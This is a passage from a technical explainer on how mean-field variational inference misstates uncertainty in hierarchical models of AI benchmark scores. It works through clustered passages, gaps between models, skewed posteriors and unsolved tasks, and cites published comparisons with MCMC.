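The centred form is better when σ_b² is greater than σ_w²/K, or equivalently when ρ is greater than 1/(K + 1). With five questions per passage, the threshold is 0.17. For the same ten passages, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is:

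| Intraclass correlation | Correct standard error | No cluster effects | Mean-field, non-centred | Mean-field, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.7 points | 93% | 92% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 8.4 points | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10.5 points | 81% | 73% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 12.2 points | 74% | 58% | 93% |

The non-centred form is always worse than leaving out the clusters, because its variance is (1 − ρ) times the variance for independent items. Its interval gets shorter as clustering gets stronger, when it should get wider. The centred form is better than leaving out the clusters only when ρ is above 1/K, which is 0.2 here. Below that, both forms give a shorter interval for the overall mean than a mean-field fit without cluster effects.

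In this setting, the better of the two forms always keeps at least half of the variance, so its coverage is at least 83%. With the intraclass correlations calculated above, the centred form would keep about 80% of the variance on MGSM and 95% on DROP. On RACE-H, where clusters are small and weakly correlated, the non-centred form would keep about 75%.

The same rule appears in research on MCMC, where the choice affects speed instead of the final answer. Tan (2018), in *Use of model reparametrization to improve variational Bayes*, summarises the rule as centring working well when the data are highly informative about each cluster, and non-centring when they are not. *Automatic Reparameterisation of Probabilistic Programs* (Gorinova, Moore and Hoffman, 2019) derives the same pattern from a model with an exact solution. In the centred form, the prior links the cluster levels to the mean, and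 strong data weaken that link. Strong data have the opposite effect in the non-centred form, where they create a link that is absent from the prior.

Gorinova and colleagues note that users of MCMC software are often advised to non-centre their models. This is safe with MCMC because both forms have the same posterior for μ, and a poor choice mainly slows the sampler. It is riskier with mean-field inference. An evaluator who switches a non-centred MCMC model to a mean-field fit to save time may get the shortest interval in the table.

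The form that loses more variance also takes longer to fit. Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues use the fraction of missing information, which determines how quickly Gibbs sampling converges. For μ in this example, this fraction equals the share of variance that mean-field loses. Tan and Nott (2012), in *Variational Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Partially Noncentered Parametrizations*, point out that coordinate ascent converges at the same rate as Gibbs sampling when the posterior is normal. In the example, each cycle multiplies the error in the mean by 0.68 in the non-centred form and by 0.32 in the centred form. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 12 cycles in the non-centred form and four in the centred form.

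### More questions and more levels can make it worse

Increasing the number of questions on each of the ten passages from five to 20 lowers the correct standard error only slightly, from 10.5 points to 9.2. With only ten passages, it can't fall below 8.7 points however many questions are added. The non-centred mean-field standard error falls from 5.9 points to 3.0, and its coverage drops from 73% to 47%. The centred standard error stays at 8.7 points, and its coverage rises from 89% to 94%.

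Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023), in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, prove a general version of this result for cluster effects written as deviations. They measure accuracy with the uncertainty quantification fraction, which is the smallest ratio of approximate to true variance over all linear combinations of the unknowns. A value of 1 means that mean-field understates no variance, and a value near 0 means that it leaves out nearly all the variance of at least one combination. If the number of clusters stays fixed while the number of observations n grows, the fraction falls to zero in proportion to 1/n. In the example, the fraction is 0.17 with five questions per passage and 0.05 with 20. For the overall mean, the approximate variance is 32% of the true variance with five questions and 10% with 20.

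Extra levels in the model have a similar effect. Suppose that the within-passage variance of 0.175 consists of 0.1 from lasting differences between questions and 0.075 from variation between trials on the same question. A more detailed model would give each question its own deviation, as the hierarchical model with 54 unknowns does. The true variance of the mean is still 0.011. But mean-field now holds the question deviations fixed as well, so only the trial variation is left:

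0.075/50 = 0.0015

The mean-field standard error is 3.9 points, compared with the correct 10.5, and its interval has 53% coverage. With ten trials per question, the mean-field variance would shrink by another factor of ten, while the correct standard error would fall only to 9.8 points. Writing every level in centred form avoids this problem because only the passage levels are then linked directly to the overall mean, and the mean-field standard error stays at 8.7 points.

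### Right-or-wrong answers on the logit scale

Real evaluation models usually work on the logit scale and have to estimate the variance between clusters. The rule for choosing a form still applies approximately. An answer with success probability p carries p(1 − p) units of information about the logit, so the centred form is better when the variance between clusters, in squared logits, is greater than

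1 / [K × p(1 − p)]

With five questions per passage and 80% accuracy, the threshold is a variance of 1/(5 × 0.16) = 1.25, or a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits. Passages one standard deviation below and above average would then have accuracies of about 57% and 92%. At 95% accuracy, the threshold rises to a standard deviation of about 2.1 logits, because nearly all the answers are correct and each one provides little information. The non-centred form will therefore often be the better choice for a small test on which the AI model scores very high or very low, even when the passages differ a good deal.

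Tan and Nott compared the two forms against long MCMC runs on medical data and simulations. Their approximation treats the overall coefficients, the spread between clusters and each cluster's effects as independent blocks. The table shows the posterior standard deviation of the intercept, which plays the role of μ. The epilepsy data are counts, and the other datasets contain yes-or-no results.

| Data | Clusters × results in each | MCMC | Mean-field, non-centred | Mean-field, centred |
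|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50 × 8 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Epileptic seizures | 59 × 4 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Toenail infections | 294 × up to 7 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Wheezing in children | 537 × 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Neither form is consistently better, and both are too narrow in every row. The centred form did better on the toenail data because the patients differed so much, with a standard deviation of about 4 logits. The non-centred form did better on the simulated clusters, where the standard deviation was only about 1.2 logits.

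The wheezing data show that the rule has limits. Wheezing was rare, and the threshold formula predicts that the two forms will do about equally well, so each should keep about 71% of the standard deviation. Each kept only about 36%. Part of the additional loss probably arose because the formula treats the variance between children as known, whereas the fit had to estimate it and approximated it as independent of the intercept.

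An evaluator who can't tell which form is better can fit both and compare their evidence lower bounds. Both forms have the same log p(y), so the higher bound indicates the closer approximation. In the normal example, the gap between log p(y) and the best bound is

½ ln( true variance of μ / mean-field variance of μ )

which is 0.57 for the non-centred form and 0.19 for the centred form. The difference of 0.38 is small enough for noise in the estimated bounds to hide, so the evaluator would need to average many draws. In all four rows of the table, the form with the higher bound gave an intercept standard deviation at least as close to the MCMC value as the other form did.

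## Which reported results are too certain, and which are not?

Evaluators often report a combination of unknowns, such as the gap between two AI models or the average accuracy over several passages. A single mean-field fit can understate the uncertainty of one combination, overstate that of another and get a third exactly right, depending on how the unknowns in each combination are correlated in the posterior.

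### Sums and differences

Take two unknowns with the same posterior variance v and a correlation of r. Mean-field gives each a variance of v(1 − r²) and treats them as independent, so their sum and their difference both get a variance of 2v(1 − r²). The true variances are:

- sum: 2v(1 + r)
- difference: 2v(1 − r)

Since 1 − r² equals (1 − r)(1 + r), mean-field multiplies the variance of the sum by 1 − r and the variance of the difference by 1 + r. At a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance of the sum and increases the variance of the difference by 50%. Mean-field therefore makes sums look too certain and differences too uncertain when the correlation is positive, and does the opposite when it is negative.

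*Streamlined Variational Inference for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Menictas, Di Credico and Wand, 2019) reports that the strictest of its three mean-field approximations gives "overly large variances". This is impossible for a single unknown with a normal posterior, so the remark may refer to predictions for a particular person and test item, whose variance can be overstated because they add up negatively correlated effects.

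### Several AI models on the same 30 items

Suppose several AI models attempt the same 30 items once each. The score of AI model a on item i is

yₐᵢ = θₐ + bᵢ + eₐᵢ

Here θₐ is the AI model's level, its expected accuracy on new items of this kind. The item effect bᵢ is how much easier item i is than average, and its variance is 0.15. The residual eₐᵢ has a variance of 0.10. As in the example with ten passages, the scores are treated as normal and the variances as known. The priors on the levels are flat.

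An AI model's average score misses its level for two reasons: the 30 items may be unusually easy or hard, and the residuals may not average to zero. The error variance is

(0.15 + 0.10)/30 = 0.0083

which gives a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. For the gap between two AI models, subtract their scores on the same item:

y₁ᵢ − y₂ᵢ = θ₁ − θ₂ + e₁ᵢ − e₂ᵢ

A hard item lowers both scores equally, so the item effect cancels in the gap between them. That leaves only the two residuals, which give the gap an error variance of (0.10 + 0.10)/30 = 0.0067 and a standard error of 8.2 points.

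Mean-field treats all the levels and item effects as independent, so it calculates the variance of each level as if the item effects were known. This gives 0.10/30 = 0.0033, or a standard deviation of 5.8 points instead of 9.1. For the gap, it adds two of these variances and gets 0.0067, or 8.2 points, which is exactly right because an evaluator would learn nothing more about the gap from knowing the item effects.

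This result differs from the rule for differences because the approximation also includes the item effects as independent unknowns. If the two levels were the only unknowns, for instance because the analyst had already averaged over the item effects, their posterior correlation of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 would make the approximate variance of the gap 1.6 times too large. Each level would keep 64% of its variance, and the standard error of the gap would be 10.3 points. Including the item effects reduces the share to 40%, and this extra shrinkage exactly offsets the inflation.

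With four AI models, the results are:

| Quantity | Correct standard error | Mean-field | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of one AI model | 9.1 points | 5.8 points | 40% |
| Gap between two AI models | 8.2 points | 8.2 points | 100% |
| Average level of all four | 7.6 points | 2.9 points | 14% |

Mean-field approximation understates uncertainty most for the average of the four levels because that average is a sum of positively correlated unknowns. If the items are easier than usual, all four scores are too high, and averaging over AI models does not remove that error. A nominal 95% mean-field interval contains the true average only 54% of the time, compared with 78% for a single level.

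### Thresholds and rankings

The same mean-field fit can therefore overstate the certainty that an AI model is above a safety threshold and still give the right probability that it is better than another model. Suppose one AI model scores 60% on the 30 items, another scores 50%, and a policy sets a threshold at 50%. The exact posterior gives a probability of 86% that the first model's level is above the threshold, while mean-field gives 96%. An evaluator who requires 95% confidence would wrongly treat the mean-field result as sufficient. Both methods give a probability of 89% that the first model is better than the second.

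*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between relative and absolute reliability. Relative reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between AI models, where only variation that can change the models' order counts as error. Absolute reliability also counts errors that shift every model's score equally, such as those from an easy set of tasks. On nine agent benchmarks, absolute reliability was consistently lower, and for several it stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the ranking more reliable.

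In the 30-item example, the error variance per AI model is 0.0033 for a ranking and 0.0083 for an absolute level. The mean-field approximation gives 0.0033 for the level, so it omits the error that makes absolute reliability lower than relative reliability. If the true levels of the AI models have a standard deviation of 10 points, relative reliability is 0.75 and absolute reliability is 0.55. An evaluator who calculated absolute reliability from the mean-field variances would get 0.75 instead of 0.55.

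The variances in the example are realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of AI models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two AI models' scores on a question is about the same as the variance of one AI model's score. In the example these are 0.20 and 0.25. If they were equal, the correlation between the two levels would be 0.5, and mean-field would keep half the variance of each level. The interval for a level would then have about 83% coverage.

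An evaluator can also check the uncertainty in the gap between two AI models' scores without a Bayesian model by calculating the paired standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item-by-item score differences divided by the square root of the number of items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this calculation to more than two models. The differences can't be used to check the uncertainty in a single model's score level, because they contain no information about whether the items are typical.

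Item effects also cancel on the logit scale when two AI models are compared. In the earlier Rasch example with a nearly flat prior on difficulty, mean-field gave each of four abilities less than half the correct standard deviation. For the gap between two of those abilities, mean-field gives the correct standard deviation, 0.54 logits. The match is exact only because every AI model in the example has the same chance of success. With two AI models, one succeeding on 95% of items and the other on 50%, the difficulties don't cancel completely, but mean-field still gives about 95% of the correct variance for the gap.

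### When the gap is too certain as well

The item effects cancel only if the AI models attempt the same items, as Hardy and colleagues point out for rankings in general. If two AI models take different sets of 30 items, the correct standard error of the gap is 12.9 points, because one set may be easier than the other. Mean-field still gives 8.2 points, and its interval covers the true gap 78% of the time. Public leaderboards often have this problem to some degree, because they lack results for many combinations of AI model and task.

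Some effects don't cancel even on shared items. One AI model may be unusually good at a particular item for its overall level, which statisticians call an interaction between AI model and item. With one trial per item, this interaction can't be separated from ordinary variation between trials, so both are part of the residual. If trials are repeated, an analyst can estimate each interaction as a separate unknown, but mean-field then holds these unknowns fixed too.

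Suppose that 0.02 of the residual variance comes from interactions and 0.08 from variation between trials. Wang found a similar balance on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where differences between questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a gap as variation between trials. With ten trials per item, the correct error variance of the gap is

2 × (0.02 + 0.08/10)/30 = 0.0019

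and the standard error is 4.3 points. Mean-field drops the interaction term, so its standard error is 2.3 points and its interval has a coverage of 71%. Further trials make this worse, because they shrink the only part of the variance that mean-field counts.

On GAIA, Hardy and colleagues attributed about 10% of the variance on the logit scale to interactions between AI models and tasks, and only 4% to general differences between AI models. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives an AI model its tools. Rankings of specific combinations of AI model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of AI models alone had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. A mean-field fit that includes an effect for each combination would also hold those effects fixed, and so understate the uncertainty about which AI model is better with other scaffolds.

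Interactions also occur between AI models and whole subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 AI models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The ranking was clear when they treated every combination of question and prompt as an independent observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped and three AI models could each have ranked fourth. Both analyses compared AI models on identical questions, which cancelled shared difficulty, so the additional uncertainty came from AI models having different strengths in different subjects.

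### Accuracy on the passages actually tested

Mean-field can also make an interval too wide. In the earlier example with five questions on each of ten passages, the variance was 0.075 between passages and 0.175 within them. An evaluator may want the average accuracy over these ten passages instead of the overall mean μ. That average is μ + c̄, where c̄ is the average of the ten passage deviations. Whether the passages are typical no longer matters, so the correct error variance is only 0.175/50 = 0.0035, which gives a standard error of 5.9 points.

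When the statistical model describes passages by their deviations, mean-field adds the variances of μ and c̄ as if the two were independent. The variance of μ is 0.0035. Each deviation has a variance of

1 / (1/0.075 + 5/0.175) = 0.0239

so the average of ten has a variance of 0.0024. The total is 0.0059, and the standard error is 7.7 points instead of 5.9. In the exact posterior, μ and c̄ have a correlation of −0.83, because the data determine their sum much better than either part. Mean-field ignores this, so its nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 99%.

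| Quantity | Correct standard error | Mean-field, deviations | Mean-field, levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over new passages | 10.5 points | 5.9 points | 8.7 points |
| Average over the ten tested passages | 5.9 points | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| One tested passage | 15.8 points | 16.5 points | 15.4 points |
| Gap between two tested passages | 21.8 points | 21.8 points | 21.8 points |

In the form with deviations, mean-field puts the top two rows in the wrong order, reporting less uncertainty about passages the AI model has never seen than about the ten it was tested on. Widening every interval by the same factor can't correct this, because the variance is about three times too small for new passages and 1.7 times too large for the tested ones. Mean-field reports the right uncertainty for the gap between two passages in both forms, because the overall mean cancels.

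Odgers and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear regression: averaged over the inputs in the data, mean-field gives predictions at least as much variance as the exact posterior does. Their theorem assumes that all the coefficients have the same prior variance, which is not true of μ and the deviations here. But the result needs only independent priors. For both the exact posterior and the mean-field approximation,

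Σ (variance of the predicted score on each item) / σ_w² + Σ (variance of each unknown) / (its prior variance) = number of unknowns

where σ_w² is the variance within passages. Mean-field never increases the variance of an individual unknown, so it can only reduce the second sum. The first sum must then rise to keep the total the same. In the example there are 11 unknowns. Mean-field reduces the second sum from 3.86 to 3.18, and the first rises from 7.14 to 7.82. The flat prior on μ adds nothing to the second sum.

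The argument fails when the statistical model describes passages by their levels, because the levels all depend on μ and are not independent in the prior. The intervals in the last column of the table can therefore be too short for the tested passages.

Mean-field predictions can be far too uncertain when many coefficients affect the data only through their sum. Odgers and colleagues constructed such a case with 1,024 coefficients. The data narrowed the exact posterior considerably but left the mean-field prediction almost as uncertain as the prior.

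Goplerud and colleagues modelled turnout in the 2004 and 2008 US elections for 4,080 types of voter, defined by age, ethnicity, income and state, and compared the mean-field results with long MCMC runs. Mean-field understated the variance for rare types and often greatly overstated it for common ones. For common types, as for the ten tested passages, the data determine the sum of the effects well but leave the individual effects uncertain.

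### How bad the worst combination can be

The uncertainty quantification fraction, which Goplerud and colleagues use to measure the worst combination, is

UQF = min over w of [ variance of Σ wₖzₖ under q ] / [ variance of Σ wₖzₖ under the posterior ]

where the zₖ are the unknowns and the weights wₖ can be any numbers that aren't all zero. For a normal posterior, the fraction of the best mean-field approximation is never above 1.

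Their Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on this fraction for a hierarchical model with an overall mean and one or more sets of effects, such as passages or domains. Let n be the number of observations and G_s the number of groups in set s. Then

UQF ≤ 1 − max over s of √( nD / (G_s T_s + nD) )

For normal scores with known variances, D is 1/σ_w² and T_s is 1 divided by the variance of the effects in set s. The theorem makes these assumptions:

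- Each group effect only moves its results up or down, which statisticians call a random intercept.
- The prior on the overall mean is flat.
- The approximation to the variance terms is held fixed.
- The approximation makes the overall mean and the sets of effects independent of one another.

For the ten passages, nD is 50/0.175 = 286 and GT is 10/0.075 = 133. The expression under the root is 286/419 = 0.68, so the limit is 1 − √0.68 = 0.17. The passages are a single set of equally sized clusters, so the fraction equals the limit.

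The combination with this fraction is roughly μ − 1.2c̄, which no evaluator would report. The fraction is therefore a warning about the whole fit, and an evaluator can't use it to correct a particular interval. It also doesn't show whether any intervals are too wide, because it is only the smallest ratio.

### Why more questions per passage make the fraction smaller

The limit depends on n and G_s only through n/G_s, the average number of observations per group, so it falls when an evaluator adds questions to the same passages. With 100 questions per passage, the fraction is about 0.01. More questions give a more precise estimate of each sum μ + cⱼ, but they can't determine how much of it is μ, because that depends on how typical the ten passages are. Mean-field leaves out this remaining uncertainty because it holds the deviations fixed.

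Adding passages with five questions each leaves the fraction at 0.17. Suppose an evaluator is limited to 200 questions. The correct standard error for the overall mean is 9.2 points with ten passages of 20 questions each, and 5.2 points with 40 passages of five each. Mean-field gives 3.0 points for both designs because its variance depends only on the total number of questions. An evaluator who used it to plan a test would see no benefit in writing more passages.

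Testing more AI models on the same items also gives each group more observations, because each item then has more answers. If the levels in the 30-item example come from a shared distribution with a flat prior on its mean, the item effects alone limit the fraction to at most 0.07 with four AI models and 0.015 with 22. The interval for the gap between two AI models can still be right, because the fraction describes only the worst combination.

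### Limits of the theorem

Theorem 2 does not cover group effects that change the influence of another variable. For example, extra reasoning time might help an AI model more in mathematics than in law. A statistical model that allows for this, with a separate effect of reasoning time for each subject, would fall outside the theorem.

For right-or-wrong answers, the theorem covers one method, which adds an auxiliary unknown for each answer. D is then the average of the answers' weights, each of which is at most 0.25. If accuracy is near 80% and the standard deviation between passages is one logit, the weight is about 0.2, and five questions per passage give a limit of about 0.29. ADVI doesn't use these auxiliary unknowns, and in simulations with right-or-wrong outcomes, Goplerud and colleagues found it outperformed their own methods on the smaller problems. The theorem may therefore be too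 pessimistic for a small evaluation fitted with ADVI.

The theorem also holds the approximation to the variance terms fixed, while a real fit has to estimate them. Goplerud and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations with two crossed sets of 32 to 1,024 groups each, with unequal numbers of observations per group. The fraction still fell as the data grew, at about the rate the theorem predicts. In the turnout data, it was close to zero for all nine statistical models they fitted. But even their smallest simulation had 32 groups in each set, and an evaluation with ten passages has far less information about how much passages vary.

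## What else goes wrong when there are very few items or clusters?

Some errors in a small evaluation would remain even if the unknowns were independent. A normal curve fits a skewed posterior badly, and a handful of clusters gives little information about how much clusters vary. When all the AI models pass an item, or all fail it, the prior largely determines that item's estimated difficulty.

### Ten correct answers out of ten

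If an AI model answers all ten items correctly and the prior is uniform, the exact posterior for its accuracy is Beta(11, 1), with a 95% interval from 71.5% to 99.8%. ADVI would fit a normal curve to the logit of the accuracy. On that scale, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1.32 and a long tail towards high values. The best normal curve has a mean of 2.86 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Converted back to accuracy, the fitted 95% interval is about 67% to 99.3%.

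The fitted interval is too short in logits but too long in percentage points. The normal curve misses the long upper tail, so the upper end falls from 6.1 logits to 5.0, a drop of only half a percentage point of accuracy. The lower end falls from 0.92 logits to 0.70, a drop of almost five percentage points. The average accuracy is still exactly right, at 11/12. The independence assumption has no effect here because there is only one unknown.

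The error matters most for claims about very high or very low rates. The exact posterior gives a 10% probability that the accuracy is above 99%, while the fitted curve gives 6%. The same numbers apply in reverse when an AI model fails all ten tasks in a test for a dangerous capability. The exact interval for its success rate is 0.2% to 28.5%, but the fitted interval extends to 33%.

Adding items removes this error only if the AI model gets some of them wrong. After 100 correct answers out of 100, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 3.6% and the fitted one is 4.2%. The gap is much smaller in percentage points than it was with ten items, but the fitted limit is still about a sixth too high, as it was then. If every answer is correct, the posterior stays skewed on the logit scale no matter how many items there are. With 16 correct out of 20, the fitted interval was only about one percentage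 point off.

The choice of prior can matter more than the shape of the curve. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform one, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. When a model answers ten out of ten items correctly, it raises the lower end of the exact interval from 71.5% to 78%.

### The funnel

A hierarchical model also has to estimate σ_b, the standard deviation between clusters. If σ_b is close to zero, the cluster effects must be too, and if it is large, they can spread out. Plotting one cluster effect against the logarithm of σ_b therefore gives a shape called a funnel, which is narrow where σ_b is small and wide where it is large.

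*Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) explains that this shape is hard for MCMC too. Steps small enough for the funnel's narrow neck explore its wide mouth too slowly, and a sampler that never enters the neck can still appear to have converged.

Mean-field approximation has a different problem, which is easiest to see without any data. *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) uses a funnel of this kind as a test case. Let λ be the logarithm of the between-cluster variance, with λ ~ Normal(0, 1), and let each of J cluster effects have variance e^λ. The log density is

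log p(λ, c) = −λ²/2 − Jλ/2 − e^(−λ) Σ cⱼ²/2 + constant

For independent normal factors, the best fit gives λ the correct mean of zero but a variance of

1 / (1 + J/2)

The true standard deviation of log σ_b² is 1, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.41 with ten clusters and 0.22 with 40. With ten clusters, the 95% interval for σ_b should be 0.38 to 2.7, but mean-field gives 0.67 to 1.5.

The term J/2 is exactly the information about λ that observing J cluster effects directly would provide. Mean-field calculates the uncertainty in the spread as if the cluster effects were known, just as it does for the overall mean. Here, adding clusters to the model reduces the approximation's uncertainty about how much they vary, even though there are no data.

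### How the overall mean becomes too certain

With real data, the uncertainty in σ_b should also widen the interval for the overall mean. The exact posterior for the mean averages over all plausible values of σ_b, including large ones that would make the mean very uncertain, so it has thicker tails than a normal distribution.

A factorised fit loses most of this effect, as the algorithm in Goplerud (2020), *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Non-Nested Binomial Hierarchical Models Using Variational Inference*, shows. The algorithm updates the group effects using a single number for the spread, the average of 1/σ_b². When it updates the spread, it adds one degree of freedom per group, however many observations each group has. The corresponding update in Parra-Aldana and Sosa (2025), *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models*, also counts clusters rather than observations.

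Suppose an AI model answers about 80% of 18 questions correctly on each of several passages. The sampling variance of each passage's estimate is then about 0.35 squared logits. Suppose also that the variance of these estimates across passages is 1.1, and that σ_b has a uniform prior. To isolate the effect of the spread, the approximation here keeps all the correlations between the overall mean and the passage effects, and treats only σ_b as independent. The table gives 95% intervals in logits.

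| Passages | Spread, exact | Spread, factorised | Overall mean, exact | Overall mean, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0.7 to 3.2 | ±1.62 | ±1.11 |
| 10 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 1.8 | ±0.79 | ±0.71 |

With five passages, the exact interval for accuracy on a typical passage is 44% to 95%, while the factorised interval is 57% to 92% and contains only 88% of the exact posterior probability. With ten passages, the factorised interval contains 93%. A fit that also separates the overall mean from the passage effects would add this error to the losses described earlier.

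Part of the shortfall comes from averaging 1/σ_b², because small values of σ_b dominate that average. In the ten-passage fit, the between-passage variance averages 1.22 under the approximation, but the approximation uses 0.95 to calculate the uncertainty in the mean.

Writing more questions about the same passages makes the problem slightly worse. With unlimited questions about J passages, the exact posterior for the mean is a t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom, but the factorised posterior is still normal. Its interval is then 62% of the correct length with five passages and 85% with ten, compared with 69% and 89% in the table. Adding passages does help, and with 40 passages of 18 questions each, the interval is only about 2% too short.

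Researchers who combine medical studies have the same difficulty, because they often have only two or three. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, found that standard intervals, which ignore the uncertainty in the spread between studies, have poor coverage with only two studies. Two common corrections generally gave intervals too long to be useful. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (2018) found that, in simulations with few studies, Bayesian intervals had better coverage than intervals based on a normal approximation, except in some cases where the studies differed greatly.

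With few clusters, the Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior. With two clusters, a uniform prior on σ_b doesn't give a valid posterior, because the posterior density has an infinite integral. An evaluator with two or three clusters therefore has to decide in advance which values of σ_b are plausible, and should report how much the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

### Published comparisons with MCMC

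Goplerud tested several factorisations on 100 simulated data sets. Each had 1,000 yes-or-no results, ten measured variables and two crossed sets of ten groups. The true standard deviation between groups was one logit. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Method | Coefficients of the measured variables | Group effects |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.9% | 96.0% |
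| Only the spreads and auxiliary unknowns separate | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Coefficients and each set of group effects also separate | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Mean-field ADVI | 79.6% | 83.0% |

The second row is the closest to the passage example. Keeping the coefficients and group effects together recovered most of the coverage, but coverage was still 2.6 percentage points below HMC's in both columns. Some of that gap may come from the auxiliary unknowns.

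These simulations probably understate the problem for a small evaluation's headline score. Each group had about 100 observations, and the first column covers the effects of measured variables, which vary within groups. The overall mean depends much more on the number of groups.

A spatial model provides more direct evidence that the spread is the cause. *A Scalable Variational Bayes Approach* (2024) compared two variational fits with MCMC on 500 locations. One fit averaged over a grid of values for two parameters, including the variance of the spatial effects, and its posteriors were close to those from MCMC. The other left that variance out of the grid and understated the posterior variances, particularly for the parameter it left out.

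Both the estimate of the spread and its interval can be wrong. *Metric Gaussian Variational Inference* (2019) fitted a logistic model with an effect for each US state and found that the method's estimate of the between-state standard deviation was systematically shifted relative to HMC's. The method otherwise matched HMC better than the other methods tested, including mean-field ADVI.

Methods that look for the most probable combination of values can do much worse, because the density in a funnel can be highest deep in the neck. In one example in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, this kind of estimate put the between-group variance far too low and made all the group effects almost equal. The mean-field estimates of the same quantities were close to the MCMC ones. If every cluster effect is pulled almost to zero, an evaluator should check whether the program returned only the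 most probable values instead of approximating the whole posterior.

Some estimates need a very large number of clusters to be accurate. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) simulated counts in groups of ten and fitted them with Stan's ADVI. The estimated intercept was not close to its true value until there were 20,000 observations, or 2,000 groups. The paper also notes that optimisers like ADVI's find only local solutions, so the approximating family may not be the only cause of the error.

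### When every AI model passes or fails an item

Suppose four AI models of average ability, known to be zero on the logit scale, all fail a task. In a Rasch model, the probability of four failures is 82% if the task's difficulty is 3 logits, 97% if it is 5, and practically 100% if it is 15. We can therefore rule out an easy task, but we can't tell a hard one from an impossible one. The posterior mean difficulty is 1.1 logits if the prior on difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, and 5.0 logits if the standard deviation is 5.

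Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *OpenGameEval* with a benchmark of tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for making games. They tested 13 AI models on 84 core tasks, with 16 attempts per task. In 54.7% of the 1,092 model-task pairs, the AI model either passed all 16 attempts or failed them all. They then fitted an item response model with a difficulty and a discrimination for each task. For this they used MCMC (an automatically tuned version of HMC) rather than variational inference.

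Turkel and colleagues write that each all-pass or all-fail result pushes difficulty towards infinity, and that only the prior keeps it finite. The problem is worst for the six tasks that none of the 13 AI models ever solved and the four that all of them solved every time. On other tasks, differences between the AI models give some information about the task's difficulty.

To see how much the prior mattered, they refitted the model with much wider priors:

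| Quantity | Original priors | Wide priors |
|---|---|---|
| Range of difficulties (logits) | −2.2 to 3.1 | −11.1 to 16.0 |
| Typical spread of difficulties | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Median discrimination | 1.96 | 0.42 |
| Difficulty of the six unsolved tasks | about 2.3 | about 11.8 |
| Discrimination of the six unsolved tasks | about 6.3 | about 1.3 |

The order of the tasks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.999 for both difficulty and discrimination. A ranking of tasks can therefore be reliable even when the difficulty values mean little, so Turkel and colleagues base their conclusions on rankings. The ten uninformative tasks don't affect the order of the AI models.

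Even ranking tasks by estimated discrimination can mislead when some tasks are unsolved. All six unsolved tasks ranked in the top 12, although they provide no information about which AI model is better. An evaluator who built a shorter test from the highest-ranked tasks would therefore include several useless ones. Wider credible intervals are a warning sign, and they were about 4.6 times wider for these six tasks than for the others.

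A mean-field fit could remove that warning. For an unsolved task, difficulty and discrimination trade off against each other. Switching between the two sets of priors changed both parameters by a factor of about five, but changed their product only from about 14.5 to 15.3. A factorised approximation can't represent this trade-off, so it would probably concentrate around one combination and give short intervals for both parameters. Turkel and colleagues did not run such a fit, so their results don't show how short the intervals would be.

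Adjustments to the data can also act like a prior. Turkel and colleagues counted zero passes out of 16 as half a pass, which corresponds to a success rate of 3.1%. On an unsolved task, the AI models together failed all 208 attempts. If they all had the same success rate, a uniform prior would give an upper limit of only 1.7%. The researchers describe the adjustment as a deliberate bias away from extreme values, and it is one reason they don't interpret the sizes of the task difficulties.

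### More attempts, more AI models or more clusters

More attempts by the same AI models would do little to help estimate the difficulty of a task that none of them has solved. In simulations of item response models fitted without variational inference, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that uncertainty about items shrinks with the square root of the number of AI models, while uncertainty about abilities shrinks with the square root of the number of items. They also point out that repeated queries to one AI model can reduce noise but don't add independent test-takers. Estimating the difficulty of an unsolved task requires an AI model that can sometimes solve it, and estimating the difficulty of a task that every AI model solves requires a weaker one that sometimes fails.

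Reducing uncertainty about clustering requires more clusters. The 84 core tasks in OpenGameEval use only 11 game worlds, and tasks in the same world share objects and scripts. Turkel and colleagues estimated an average intraclass correlation of zero between tasks in the same world, and their clustered standard errors were only 1.06 times as large as ordinary standard errors.

But with 11 worlds, that estimate is imprecise. If the worlds had equal numbers of tasks and the scores were normal, an estimate of zero for one AI model would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.2. The correct standard error could then be almost 1.6 times the ordinary one. To rule that out, the evaluators would need tasks set in more worlds, because the design effect grows with the number of tasks in each world.

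## How can an evaluator tell that an interval is wrong?

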